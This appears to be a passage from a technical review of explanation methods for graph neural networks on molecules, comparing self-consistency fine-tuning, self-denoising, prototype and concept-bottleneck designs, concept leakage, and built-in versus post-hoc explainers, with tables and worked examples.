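| Dataset | SMGNN | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and averaged | GSAT | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and averaged |
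|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 10.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| BENZENE | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 12.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

This is the best evidence that the two kinds of inconsistency are related, because the new loss doesn't compare networks with each other. The effect can't be due entirely to smaller explanations, which have less room to differ. On Mutagenicity, SMGNN's average score fell by about half and its SHD by 80 percent, but GSAT's average score rose slightly, from 44 to 47 percent, and its SHD still fell by 76 percent.

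The agreement may come partly from bonds that are unimportant to the prediction. According to the Paper Notes summary, fine-tuning moves the scores of these bonds to a stable level, which depends on the penalty and is 0 for SMGNN and 0.5 for GSAT. Two GSAT networks that score such a bond 0.49 and 0.51 agree almost perfectly, but a reader who applies a threshold of 0.5 could get different explanations from them.

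### Why some bonds drift

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to message passing. When the network receives its own explanation, messages across low-scoring bonds are weaker. This changes the atom vectors the extractor uses to compute its scores, so the scores can change even though the network is the same.

This doesn't explain why the marked bonds' scores hardly change. Tai and colleagues propose that training gives some bonds a latent signal, a part of their representation that doesn't depend on the surroundings. Bonds with a positive signal keep high scores, and those with a negative signal keep low ones. The rest have no signal, so their scores depend on their surroundings.

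To test this, Tai and colleagues trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with penalties of different strengths and checked whether an edge's score changed more when its neighbours' scores did. With a weak penalty, this correlation was higher for edges outside the planted shape than for edges inside it. As the penalty grew, the edges in the shape became more sensitive to their surroundings, and at the strongest setting they could be more sensitive than the others. Accuracy fell to 81 percent at that setting, compared with about 93 percent at half the strength. They conclude that too strong a penalty removes signal even from edges the network needs. Increasing the penalty is therefore not a simple way to reduce redundancy.

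The results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has located the signals inside a network. They infer the signals from the same stability that the signals are meant to explain. A simpler possibility is that marked bonds are stable partly because their scores are already close to 1. The last step in computing a score is a sigmoid, which flattens out near 0 and 1. If a change in context lowers the sigmoid's input by 1, a score of 0.99 falls only to 0.97, but a score of 0.60 falls to 0.36.

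### Lowering the scores that drift

Whatever its cause, drift can help separate superfluous bonds from important ones. Tai and colleagues call their method self-denoising. It needs no retraining, only a second pass through the network, which adds 4 to 6 percent to the computing cost. If a bond scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\left(0,\ \left(1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|\right) m^{(1)}\right)$$

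where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Take the earlier example of 1-nitropropane, where the carbon–nitrogen bond wrongly outranked one of the two marked nitrogen–oxygen bonds. With invented second-pass scores and $\eta = 1$, the correction works like this:

| Bond | First pass | Second pass | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen–oxygen, first | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Nitrogen–oxygen, second | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
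| Carbon–nitrogen | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Carbon–carbon, nearer the nitrogen | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Carbon–carbon, farther away | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The carbon–nitrogen bond moved by 0.30, so its corrected score is (1 − 0.30) × 0.70 = 0.49. Both marked bonds now rank above it, and the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1. At $\eta = 0.5$ the carbon–nitrogen bond would still score higher, 0.595 to 0.594. If the marked bond had drifted instead, the correction would have made the ranking worse.

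Self-denoising raised the average AUROC on the real benchmarks in all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets. The table compares it with self-consistency fine-tuning, in percent.

| Dataset | SMGNN | Self-denoising | Fine-tuning | GSAT | Self-denoising | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| 3MR | 97.0 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
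| BENZENE | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| Mutagenicity | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |

Only BENZENE had much room for improvement, and the gains there are substantial, but they are gains in plausibility. The corrected scores also differ from those the classifier used for its original prediction. When Tai and colleagues feed the corrected scores to the classifier, they often train it for ten more epochs (passes through the data) so that it adapts, and the explanation then belongs to a slightly different network.

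An explanation can match the marks more closely without becoming more faithful. The researchers replaced GIN, the message-passing network inside SMGNN, with another type called GraphSAGE. The AUROC on BA-2Motifs was then 99.7 percent, but 28 percent of the predicted labels changed when the network received only its own explanation. Self-denoising raised the AUROC to 99.8 percent, but 30 percent of the labels still changed, with a spread of 17 points across seeds. Unfamiliar inputs may account for some of those changes, but the changes were not apparent from the near-perfect AUROC.

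Another group, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), also found repeated passes useful. In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, they pass a graph through GSAT's extractor several times and multiply each edge's new score by its previous one. If every pass gave the same scores, multiplying them would keep the edges in the same order and the AUROC couldn't change. On Spurious-Motif with the strongest misleading correlation, the AUROC rose from 72.0 to 80.5 percent, so the later passes added information. Accuracy on the same task stayed at 44 percent, and too many passes made the results slightly worse.

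### Does stability imply faithfulness?

On the web page for the self-consistency paper, Tai and colleagues state the link to faithfulness as an implication:

$$f(e(G)) = f(G) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e(e(G)) = e(G)$$

In words, if the prediction stays the same when the network receives only the explanation, the explanation stays the same too. This is false in general. Since $f(G) = g(e(G))$, the left side means only that the classifier gives the same output for the first explanation and the second. Suppose the first consists of a nitro group and a carbon–carbon bond, and the second of the nitro group alone. A classifier that labels anything with a nitro group "toxic" gives the same output both times, although the explanation has changed. Zhao, Luo and colleagues make a similar point about post-hoc explainers in *On Consistency in Graph Neural Network Interpretation*: the same output doesn't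 guarantee that a network processed two inputs in the same way.

The published results contain a counterexample. When GSAT received its own explanations on BA-2Motifs, its predicted labels stayed the same in all ten networks, but the scores of some edges outside the planted shape changed.

The reverse implication does hold if the classifier receives only the explanation. When $e(e(G)) = e(G)$, the classifier gets the same input twice and must give the same output. This justifies the fine-tuning as a way to improve Fid−. For SMGNN on BENZENE, the fine-tuning cut the share of changed labels from 2.1 to 1.0 percent. But a low Fid− that follows from a stable extractor is weak evidence that the explanation contains the reasons for the prediction.

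The condition on the classifier also matters. For CAL, whose final prediction uses the whole graph, the share of changed labels on Mutagenicity rose from 2.1 to 4.2 percent after fine-tuning with an added penalty. GISST's extractor is nearly stable by design, but that does not stop low-scoring bonds from leaking into its classifier, and on BBBP its explanations preserved fewer predictions than random subgraphs did.

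*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) notes that an explanation that highlights everything is trivially stable, though not concise. On Mutagenicity, fine-tuning made GAT, which has no penalty on its explanations, highlight almost everything. Its average score rose from 88.7 to 99.99 percent, and the SHD between seeds was 0.04. No predicted labels changed, so by the usual measures the explanations were almost perfectly consistent and faithful. But their AUROC fell from 91.7 to 81.8 percent. Adding a size penalty raised it to 98.3 percent, the same as for fine-tuned SMGNN, which in these experiments is GAT with that penalty.

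A small explanation can also be stable and false. In Azzolin and colleagues' example of the red and blue graphs, the extractor selects a green node as the explanation. When given only that node, it selects the node again. The explanation is perfectly self-consistent, but it omits everything that determined the label.

The same extractor is inconsistent when it selects the violet node, because it treats that node alone as a tie and selects green. Adding a rule that returns the input whenever it is a single node removes the inconsistency. The self-consistency loss is then zero for every graph, and self-denoising doesn't change the scores because none of them drift. Comparing networks trained from different seeds might expose the code, since an equally accurate network can swap the two colours, but averaging those networks would only highlight both irrelevant nodes.

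## Do prototypes, concepts or rules explain better than highlighted atoms?

Some reasons for a prediction don't correspond to any small part of a molecule. Suppose a network predicts that a compound dissolves in water if it has more polar atoms (here, nitrogen and oxygen) than non-polar ones. Without its hydrogens, the amino acid glycine has two carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens, so the network predicts "soluble" by three to two. Highlighting one oxygen, or all five atoms, wouldn't show a reader that the network compared two counts. And if a network predicts that a molecule is harmless because it has no nitro group, there are no atoms to highlight.

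The problem also occurs with real molecules. In the 2025 paper that introduced SMGNN, Azzolin and colleagues examined AIDS, a dataset of compounds labelled for activity against HIV. A network can get every label right on this dataset just by counting atoms. One of their GSAT networks scored perfectly, probably by counting, but they couldn't work out its rule from the bonds it highlighted.

### When the smallest subgraph is enough

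Azzolin and colleagues compare the ideal target of subgraph selectors, the smallest subgraph with the same label as the whole molecule, with a stricter standard: the minimal sufficient reason, also called a prime implicant. A part $R$ of a molecule $G$ is a minimal sufficient reason if it meets two conditions:

1. The network gives the same label to $G$, to $R$ and to every part of $G$ that contains $R$.
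2. Nothing smaller within $R$ meets condition 1.

The smallest subgraph only has to produce the label on its own, while a minimal sufficient reason must also keep producing it as other atoms and bonds are added back.

The two coincide when a positive prediction rests on a rule of the form "there are atoms such that …". "Contains a nitro group" is such a rule, because putting back the rest of the molecule can't remove the nitro group. Most planted-motif benchmarks use rules like this, so the smallest subgraph is a sensible target for them.

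For rules that compare counts, the smallest subgraph and the minimal sufficient reason differ. A single oxygen from glycine has more polar atoms than non-polar ones (one to none), so it is a smallest subgraph for "soluble". Adding back both carbons changes the prediction. The minimal sufficient reason is all three polar atoms, since two would only tie with the carbons.

Azzolin and colleagues also show that the two rules described earlier, "has at least one bond" and "every atom has a bond", have the same smallest subgraphs but different minimal sufficient reasons. In cyclopropane, a ring of three carbons, the minimal sufficient reason is one bond for the first rule. The second rule needs two, because if only one bond were kept, the third carbon could be added back without a bond.

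Minimal sufficient reasons are not a practical replacement, however. Finding one can require running the network on every part of the molecule, and the result can be large. In a molecule of 24 atoms, a minimal sufficient reason for "every atom has a bond" contains at least 12 bonds. Minimal sufficient reasons don't explain absences well either. If a molecule has no nitro group, neither does any part of it, so any single atom is a minimal sufficient reason for "no nitro group".

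### Similarity to stored examples

A prototype network explains a prediction by comparing the molecule with stored examples, so a molecule is probably mutagenic because it resembles a stored mutagenic one. Christiansen and colleagues point out that such an explanation is faithful by construction as long as it refers to prototypes, because the final layer uses only the similarities. To highlight atoms for a chemist, the network must translate a similarity between vectors into a part of the molecule. That translation is usually inexact, so the atom-level explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful.

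The similarity formula shows why. Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, use

$$s = \ln\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the distance between a prototype's vector and the vector of the input, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose each vector is a single number, the prototype is 3, and a molecule's nitro group and ring contribute 2 and 1. With $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, the similarities are as follows:

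| Part of the molecule | Vector | $d^2$ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group and ring | 3 | 0 | 9.21 |
| Nitro group only | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Ring only | 1 | 4 | 0.22 |

The two parts together match the prototype perfectly, but their separate similarities add up to less than 1. There is no correct way to divide the combined similarity of 9.21 between them. Different structures can also share a vector. If the vector counted only elements, nitromethane and methyl nitrite would match every prototype equally well, although only nitromethane has a nitro group.

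ProtGNN displays each prototype as the closest training graph. For one mutagenic molecule, Seo and colleagues show that the displayed prototypes highlight many rings and leave out the nitro group. They consider the rings uninformative, but that is a judgement about plausibility, and the network may have used the rings.

Their own design, PGIB, first selects a subgraph, then compares only that subgraph with the prototypes. It gives each atom a probability of being kept and replaces the vectors of atoms it doesn't keep with random noise. The resulting pictures include the nitro group. But PGIB reuses atom vectors computed from the whole molecule, so it has the leak that the content-features rule was meant to prevent.

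A direct test for this kind of leak is to change atoms outside the highlighted match and recompute the similarity, which should stay the same. Christiansen and colleagues instead measured changes in the final prediction, which can reveal that an explanation is unfaithful but not whether the translation into atoms is at fault.

### Predicting from named concepts

A concept bottleneck network first estimates the values of concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs" in an X-ray, and then predicts the label from those values alone (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). For molecules, the concepts could be the numbers of polar and non-polar atoms. A final layer with weights of +1 and −1 on these counts would express the rule for glycine exactly, which no highlighted subgraph can do.

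Developers can train the two steps in three ways. In independent training, the second step learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the concept values that the trained first step predicts. In joint training, both steps learn together, and the loss combines errors in the label with errors in the concepts.

Concept explanations can mislead because a predicted concept value is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Suppose a network predicts a "nitro group" value of 0.01 for molecules that contain bromine and 0.04 for molecules that don't, though none of them has a nitro group. A chemist reads both values as "no nitro group", but the final layer can use the difference to detect bromine, which is called concept leakage.

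The best-known demonstrations come from images and artificial data. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained networks to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from one of ten medical concepts. They compared each network with an "oracle", a predictor that received the concept's true value. The jointly trained networks had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. With all ten concepts, joint training reached 0.42, hardly better than with one. The single value must therefore have carried much more information than the concept it was named after. Networks trained independently or sequentially performed much more like the oracle.

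Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that sequential training can leak too. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network on the remaining images to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every image, so they should not have helped tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two predicted values was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. How much an image looks like a four evidently depends on which digit it shows.

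In another experiment, on artificial data, the label was positive if at least two of three unrelated properties held, but the network had concepts for only two of them. If both hold, the label must be positive, and if neither holds, it must be negative. If just one holds, the label depends on the missing property and is a coin toss. A quarter of all pairs of positive and negative cases consist of two coin tosses, which count as half in the AUROC, so the highest possible score from the two true concepts is

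$$1 - \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.875$$

The jointly trained network scored 0.999, so its values for the two named concepts must also have encoded the third property. Adding an unnamed value didn't solve the problem, because it didn't reliably encode the third property in place of the named ones.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label $y$ that the soft values $\hat{c}$ add to the hard, yes-or-no concepts $c$:

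$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. In the three-property example, $y$ is equally likely to take either value in half the cases and is certain in the rest, so $H(y \mid c)$ is 0.5 bits. If the soft values determine $y$ in every case, the leakage is 0.5 bits.

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes these small differences, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can still capture a surprising amount about an image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leaks by predicting the label from only the least relevant concepts, once with the network's values and once with the true ones. Better predictions from the network's values indicate a leak.

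### Side channels

Named concepts rarely cover everything that matters, so some designs add a side channel, a set of unnamed values that bypasses the concepts and goes straight to the final layer. This improves accuracy, but the prediction may come to depend on the side channel alone, as *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) warns. Switching off the side channel and measuring how much the predictions change would reveal this dependence. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that randomly switching off parts of the side channel during training makes the network rely more on its concepts.

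In a concept intervention, the evaluator replaces a predicted concept value, for example by changing "nitro groups" from 1 to 0, and checks whether the network's prediction changes as an expert would expect. If the prediction doesn't change, it must depend on something other than that concept value.

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always harmful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete. The evidence comes mainly from photographs of birds. One network used 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values, and was trained with an extra term that rewarded correct predictions when the true concept values were inserted. It identified 73 percent of the species, compared with 48 percent for an independently trained network without a side channel, and it still responded properly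 to interventions. For each species, about 4.3 of the five largest weights in the final layer were the same in both networks. Without the extra training term, only 2.0 were the same, and interventions no longer helped.

So the named concepts can keep their proper role when a side channel is trained well. But the large gain in accuracy must have come mostly from values a reader can't interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, which seems right for a user who wants to correct the network. The less accurate network is better for someone who wants to know everything a prediction depends on.

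This also limits what interventions can show. A successful intervention is evidence that the network uses the concept, but the unnamed values may still contribute a great deal.

### Concepts for molecules

Nobody seems to have directly measured concept leakage in networks that predict molecular properties, although the designs of some of these networks encourage it. *GlassMol* (Rivera, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 200 molecular properties that the chemistry software RDKit can calculate. A language model selects the 40 most relevant to the task. A graph network or another language model then learns to estimate those 40 values, and a weighted sum of them gives the prediction. With a graph network, the average label AUROC over thirteen datasets was 0.778, compared with 0.766 for the same network without concepts.

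Rivera and colleagues describe GlassMol's explanations as "inherently faithful to the decision process". However, GlassMol combines joint training with continuous concept values, the combination that leaked badly in the X-ray experiment, and the paper reports neither a leakage test nor an intervention. Its faithfulness check compares GlassMol's explanations for two molecules with another method's output, which shows only whether the two methods agree.

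One of their results is somewhat concerning, because accuracy hardly changed when they randomly altered the concept values used for training. They interpret this as robustness to noise, but it would also happen if the final layer didn't depend much on each value meaning what its name suggests. However, choosing the concepts at random made predictions clearly worse, which would be surprising if the network bypassed the concepts completely.

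Molecules allow a cleaner test than images do, because RDKit can calculate every concept exactly. An evaluator could fit the same kind of weighted sum to the true values and compare its predictions with GlassMol's. If GlassMol predicted much better, its estimated values would probably contain extra information. Otherwise, a chemist could use the true values, which can't leak such information.

GlassMol's ranking of reasons also handles absences poorly. It calculates a concept's contribution by multiplying its value by its weight. If the concept is a plain count, the contribution for a molecule with no nitro groups is 0, even if that absence is the reason for the prediction. The chemist has to look at the weight as well.

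Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, did test interventions on molecules. Their network forms its own concepts by grouping atoms with similar vectors. On Mutagenicity, correcting fewer than ten concept assignments raised accuracy by up to about 10 percent, so the concepts do influence the prediction. The network assigns atoms to concepts by rounding the values in their vectors, but its final layer receives the unrounded values. Two atoms with values of (0.21, 0.93) and (0.40, 0.93) both round to (0, 1) and belong to the same concept, yet they give the final layer different inputs. The concepts also have no names, so people have to infer their meaning from pictures of the atoms' surroundings, which Magister and colleagues acknowledge may include irrelevant atoms.

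The most recent interventions were on a network that generates molecules instead of predicting their properties. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (Balaji, Kumar and Varshney, 2026) used small organic molecules and concepts such as "contains a four-membered ring". In a network with ten concepts, switching one on produced a valid molecule with the right feature only 32 percent of the time. That was twice the rate of a generator without a bottleneck, but switching on a concept also disturbed the other concepts more. With 35 concepts chosen to be uncorrelated, the rate was 14 percent, compared with 15 percent for the generator without a bottleneck.

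Balaji and colleagues suspect leakage but didn't measure it. Some interventions also used combinations of features that don't occur in the training data. When the researchers switched to the nearest combination that does occur, the success rate with 35 uncorrelated concepts rose to 25 percent, so leakage can't explain all the failures.

### A rule beside the subgraph

Azzolin and colleagues propose keeping the subgraph for motifs and adding a simple rule for everything else. Their dual-channel network runs an ordinary subgraph selector, such as GSAT, alongside a second predictor that adds up the features of all the atoms and calculates a weighted sum of the totals. A small network then combines the two outputs. For glycine, the totals would be two carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens, and weights of −1, +1 and +1 would again give the right rule.

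Each channel was set to zero in turn to find out which one a trained network uses. The table shows GSAT's accuracy, in percent, on three synthetic tasks.

| What decides the label | GSAT | Dual-channel GSAT | Subgraph channel cut | Rule channel cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More red or more blue nodes | 99 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| A ring and at least two red nodes | 99 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Which of three shapes is attached | 93 | 93 | 34 | 93 |

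The network relied on the rule for the colour comparison, on the subgraph for the shapes, and on both for the mixed task. Cutting the unused channel made no difference, which is strong evidence for this split. But it doesn't show that the highlighted subgraph is faithful. The subgraph channel is still a graph neural network that can count atoms without the highlighted subgraph revealing it, and ordinary GSAT got 99 percent on the colour task.

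On real molecules, the extra channel improved performance only on the AIDS task, raising GSAT's F1 score from 97 to 99. When predicting mutagenicity and blood–brain barrier crossing, the networks nearly always relied on the subgraph channel, and their performance stayed about the same. Chemists therefore gain little from the design on those two tasks, at least with such a simple rule.

On unfamiliar synthetic graphs, the second channel sometimes improved accuracy greatly and sometimes reduced it. For the mixed task, it raised SMGNN's accuracy on larger graphs from 55 to 93 percent. For the attached shapes, it lowered accuracy on one set of graphs from 62 to 43 percent.

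The faithfulness results also vary. Azzolin and colleagues divided the faithfulness of explanations with randomly shuffled scores by that of the real explanations. A ratio of 1 means the real explanations are no better than chance, and lower is better.

| Network | Ring and red nodes | Attached shapes |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 0.42 ± 0.10 | 0.78 ± 0.08 |
| Dual-channel GSAT | 0.39 ± 0.43 | 0.69 ± 0.11 |
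| SMGNN | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Dual-channel SMGNN | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

SMGNN improved greatly on the mixed task, where the rule covered the counting and the subgraph only had to show the ring. GSAT's improvement there was much smaller than the spread between runs. With or without the second channel, SMGNN's explanations for the attached shapes were no more faithful than shuffled ones. The researchers report no such scores for molecules.

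Leakage can also occur in the network that combines the channels. On the mixed task, the rule channel should switch on at two red nodes. With a standard combining network, accuracy was 95 percent, but the switching point averaged 0.17 nodes and varied widely. The combining network was apparently using the rule channel's confidence as well as its yes-or-no answer. When the researchers gradually pushed the channel outputs towards 0 and 1 during training, accuracy rose to 100 percent and the switching point rose to 1.23, which means "two or more" because red nodes come in whole numbers.

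Even a correct rule can mislead if someone shortens it too much. For AIDS, Azzolin and colleagues added the number of atoms as a feature and strongly penalised the other weights. They then summarised each network's rule as a maximum number of atoms. In eight of nine dual-channel SMGNN networks, the limit was between 12 and 15. In the ninth it was 22, but that network also had sizeable weights on three individual elements. An atom of the first element lowered its score by 0.20 for being an atom and by another 0.17 for its element. Starting from 4.48, a molecule made only of that element would reach the limit at

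$$\frac{4.48}{0.20 + 0.17} \approx 12 \text{ atoms}$$

The ninth network had therefore learned nearly the same rule as the others, and the summary "at most 22 atoms" was wrong. Counting how often the shortened rule disagrees with the network on the test molecules would have exposed the error.

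## Are built-in explanations more faithful than post-hoc explanations of the same model?

Nobody seems to know, because hardly anyone has tested it. Papers that introduce a self-explaining network often report that its explanations are better than post-hoc ones, but they usually take the post-hoc explanations from a separate, ordinary network. The two networks may rely on different evidence, so a fair test of faithfulness has to draw both explanations from the same trained network.

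### Three post-hoc explainers

GNNExplainer works on one molecule at a time. It multiplies each bond by a mask value between 0 and 1, runs the trained network on the weighted molecule, and adjusts the mask step by step. In simplified form, it minimises

$$-\ln p(y \mid G \text{ weighted by } m)\ +\ \lambda \sum_b m_b$$

where $y$ is the predicted label, $m_b$ is the mask value of bond $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping bonds. Here are three possible masks for nitromethane, with invented probabilities and $\lambda$ = 0.1:

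| Bonds kept | Probability of "toxic" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 | 0.105 + 0.3 = 0.405 |
| Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 0.88 | 0.128 + 0.2 = 0.328 |
| One nitrogen–oxygen bond | 0.40 | 0.916 + 0.1 = 1.016 |

The nitro group has the lowest loss, so GNNExplainer would highlight it.

PGExplainer has the same aim but trains a small network to predict each bond's mask value from the vectors of its two atoms. After training on many molecules, this network can explain a new molecule in a single pass. GSAT's extractor scores bonds in nearly the same way. The main difference is that PGExplainer leaves the network it explains unchanged, whereas GSAT trains its extractor and classifier together.

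Integrated gradients needs no training. It moves the input gradually from a blank molecule, with all features at zero, to the real one, and averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Suppose the output is $a \times b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two features that both equal 1 in the real molecule. Partway along the path from 0 to 1, both equal $\alpha$, so the slope with respect to $a$ is $\alpha$, which averages 0.5. Each feature therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the total change in the output.

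### Explanations from different networks

Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with post-hoc explainers in 2022. In each of ten runs, they trained an ordinary GIN separately and applied the post-hoc explainers to it. The table shows how well the explanations matched the marked bonds, as AUROC in percent. GraphMask is another post-hoc explainer that learns masks, and DIR, like GSAT, is self-explaining.

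| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutagenicity data | Spurious-Motif, 0.5 | Spurious-Motif, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 | 62.6 ± 1.4 | 58.9 ± 1.9 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 69.5 ± 5.6 | 72.3 ± 2.9 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 ± 8.1 | 62.2 ± 9.0 | 72.1 ± 5.6 | 66.7 ± 7.0 |
| DIR | 82.8 ± 11.0 | 64.4 ± 28.8 | 78.2 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 3.7 |
| GSAT | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 | 78.5 ± 3.1 | 72.0 ± 4.4 |

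Building the explanation into the model doesn't guarantee a better match. GSAT leads by a wide margin on the mutagenicity data, but DIR does no better than the post-hoc explainers on two of the four datasets, and PGExplainer does as well as GSAT on the last one.

The scores also measure plausibility, and the networks being explained differ. On Spurious-Motif, the ordinary GIN classified only 39 to 40 percent of graphs correctly, when guessing among the three classes would get 33 percent. GSAT got 53 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and 44 percent at 0.9. A network that has barely learned to recognise the shapes must be using something else, so a faithful explanation of it should get a poor AUROC.

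Miao and colleagues blame the post-hoc approach itself. The frozen network learned from whole graphs, so it may misjudge subgraphs, and the explainer can't retrain it. They also found that PGExplainer and GraphMask gave good explanations of the mutagenicity data after 5 to 10 epochs, then got much worse as their training loss continued to fall. They favour overfitting as the explanation, but the explainers may also have been getting closer to odd cues that the frozen network really used.

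They also criticize post-hoc results for depending heavily on which trained network the explainer receives. This is a weakness if the goal is to find the toxic group in the data, but if the goal is to understand how a particular network works, explanations should differ between different networks.

GSAT can also start from an existing network and fine-tune it. On Spurious-Motif at 0.5, this raised the AUROC from 78.5 to 85.6 percent but lowered accuracy from 53 to 47 percent. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the resulting explanations apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original.

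In *MEGAN*, Teufel, Torresi and colleagues (2022) describe a self-explaining network that can give separate explanations for evidence that raises a predicted value and evidence that lowers it. They tested it on 5,000 synthetic graphs in which red shapes add to the value and blue shapes subtract from it. They applied the post-hoc explainers to a separate attention network, GATv2. The table gives averages over 25 runs for versions with a single explanation. The last column shows how much more the prediction changed when they removed the explanation than when they removed a random one of the same size.

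| Method | Node AUROC | Edge AUROC | Removal effect above random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients on GATv2 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.57 ± 0.14 |
| GNNExplainer on GATv2 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.78 ± 0.20 |
| MEGAN | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.10 ± 3.03 |
| MEGAN, trained on the correct explanations | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.53 ± 0.17 |

MEGAN matches the shapes better, but its removal effect varies so much that 1.10 can't be distinguished from GNNExplainer's 0.78. Training on the correct explanations made the match almost perfect but didn't clearly increase the removal effect.

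On about 10,000 molecules with measured solubility, MEGAN and GATv2 predicted equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. MEGAN's explanations looked sensible to a chemist, with carbon structures lowering solubility and polar groups raising it. GNNExplainer's explanations of GATv2 showed no clear pattern. MEGAN's fidelity was 2.50, compared with 1.26 for GNNExplainer, but these numbers measure different things. For MEGAN, Teufel and colleagues switched off one explanation at the final pooling step instead of removing atoms, so the test can miss information leaking through the atom vectors.

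Newer comparisons have the same limitation. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) designed a network whose output is exactly the sum of contributions from each atom's features. They report that these contributions match marked atoms better than GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and GSAT do. They gave the ordinary GIN the same depth and width as their network, but the GIN and GSAT were still separate networks.

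Contributions that sum exactly to the output don't settle which atoms matter. If the output is $a \times b$ and both features equal 1, contributions of 1 and 0 add up correctly, and so do 0.5 and 0.5. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks allow a similar rewriting, but argue that theirs is more meaningful because its weights have to align with the input to produce a large output.

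Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, tested explanations of whole classes instead of single molecules. They hid the subgraphs or prototypes that a network weights most heavily for a class and checked whether its predictions changed. They report that their network, GraphOracle, did better than ProtGNN and PGIB. All three networks are self-explaining, and each was tested with its own explanation.

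### How much the network matters

B-XAIC, the benchmark of 50,000 molecules, shows how misleading a change of network can be. Proszewska and colleagues applied the same explainers to several networks. These are the average AUROCs for atoms in molecules that contain the motif:

| Explained network | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| GIN | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| GAT | 0.50 | 0.69 |
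| ProtGNN with GIN inside | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Integrated gradients is clearly ahead on GIN, and GNNExplainer is clearly ahead on GAT. The averages are rough because scores vary widely between tasks, but the gaps between networks are as large as many that papers attribute to a better explanation method.

### Two explanations from one network

The ProtGNN row is only half of a same-network comparison, because there is no score for ProtGNN's own explanations. The closest thing to a full comparison is for attention networks. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) evaluates attention weights alongside integrated gradients and GNNExplainer on synthetic graphs. It concludes that the weights, which are part of the network's computation, capture how the network behaves, provided they are combined across layers with the paper's own method, GATT. These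 networks have no separate extractor and classifier, so the result is only weak evidence about GSAT or SMGNN.

*MolLedger* (2026) points out that when the attention network LigandFormer predicts several properties at once, it uses the same attention weights for all of them. Its built-in explanation therefore can't show that one group matters for solubility and another for toxicity. Integrated gradients can show this because it computes attributions for a chosen output.

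There seems to be no published test that scores both kinds of explanation for faithfulness on one trained extractor and classifier. Such a test would be fairly simple:

1. Train a self-explaining network and freeze it.
2. Record its relevance scores for a set of test molecules.
3. Run the post-hoc explainers on the same frozen network.
4. Keep the same number of bonds from each explanation, and add a random selection of that size.
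5. Alter the molecules in the same ways for every explanation and compare how the predictions change.

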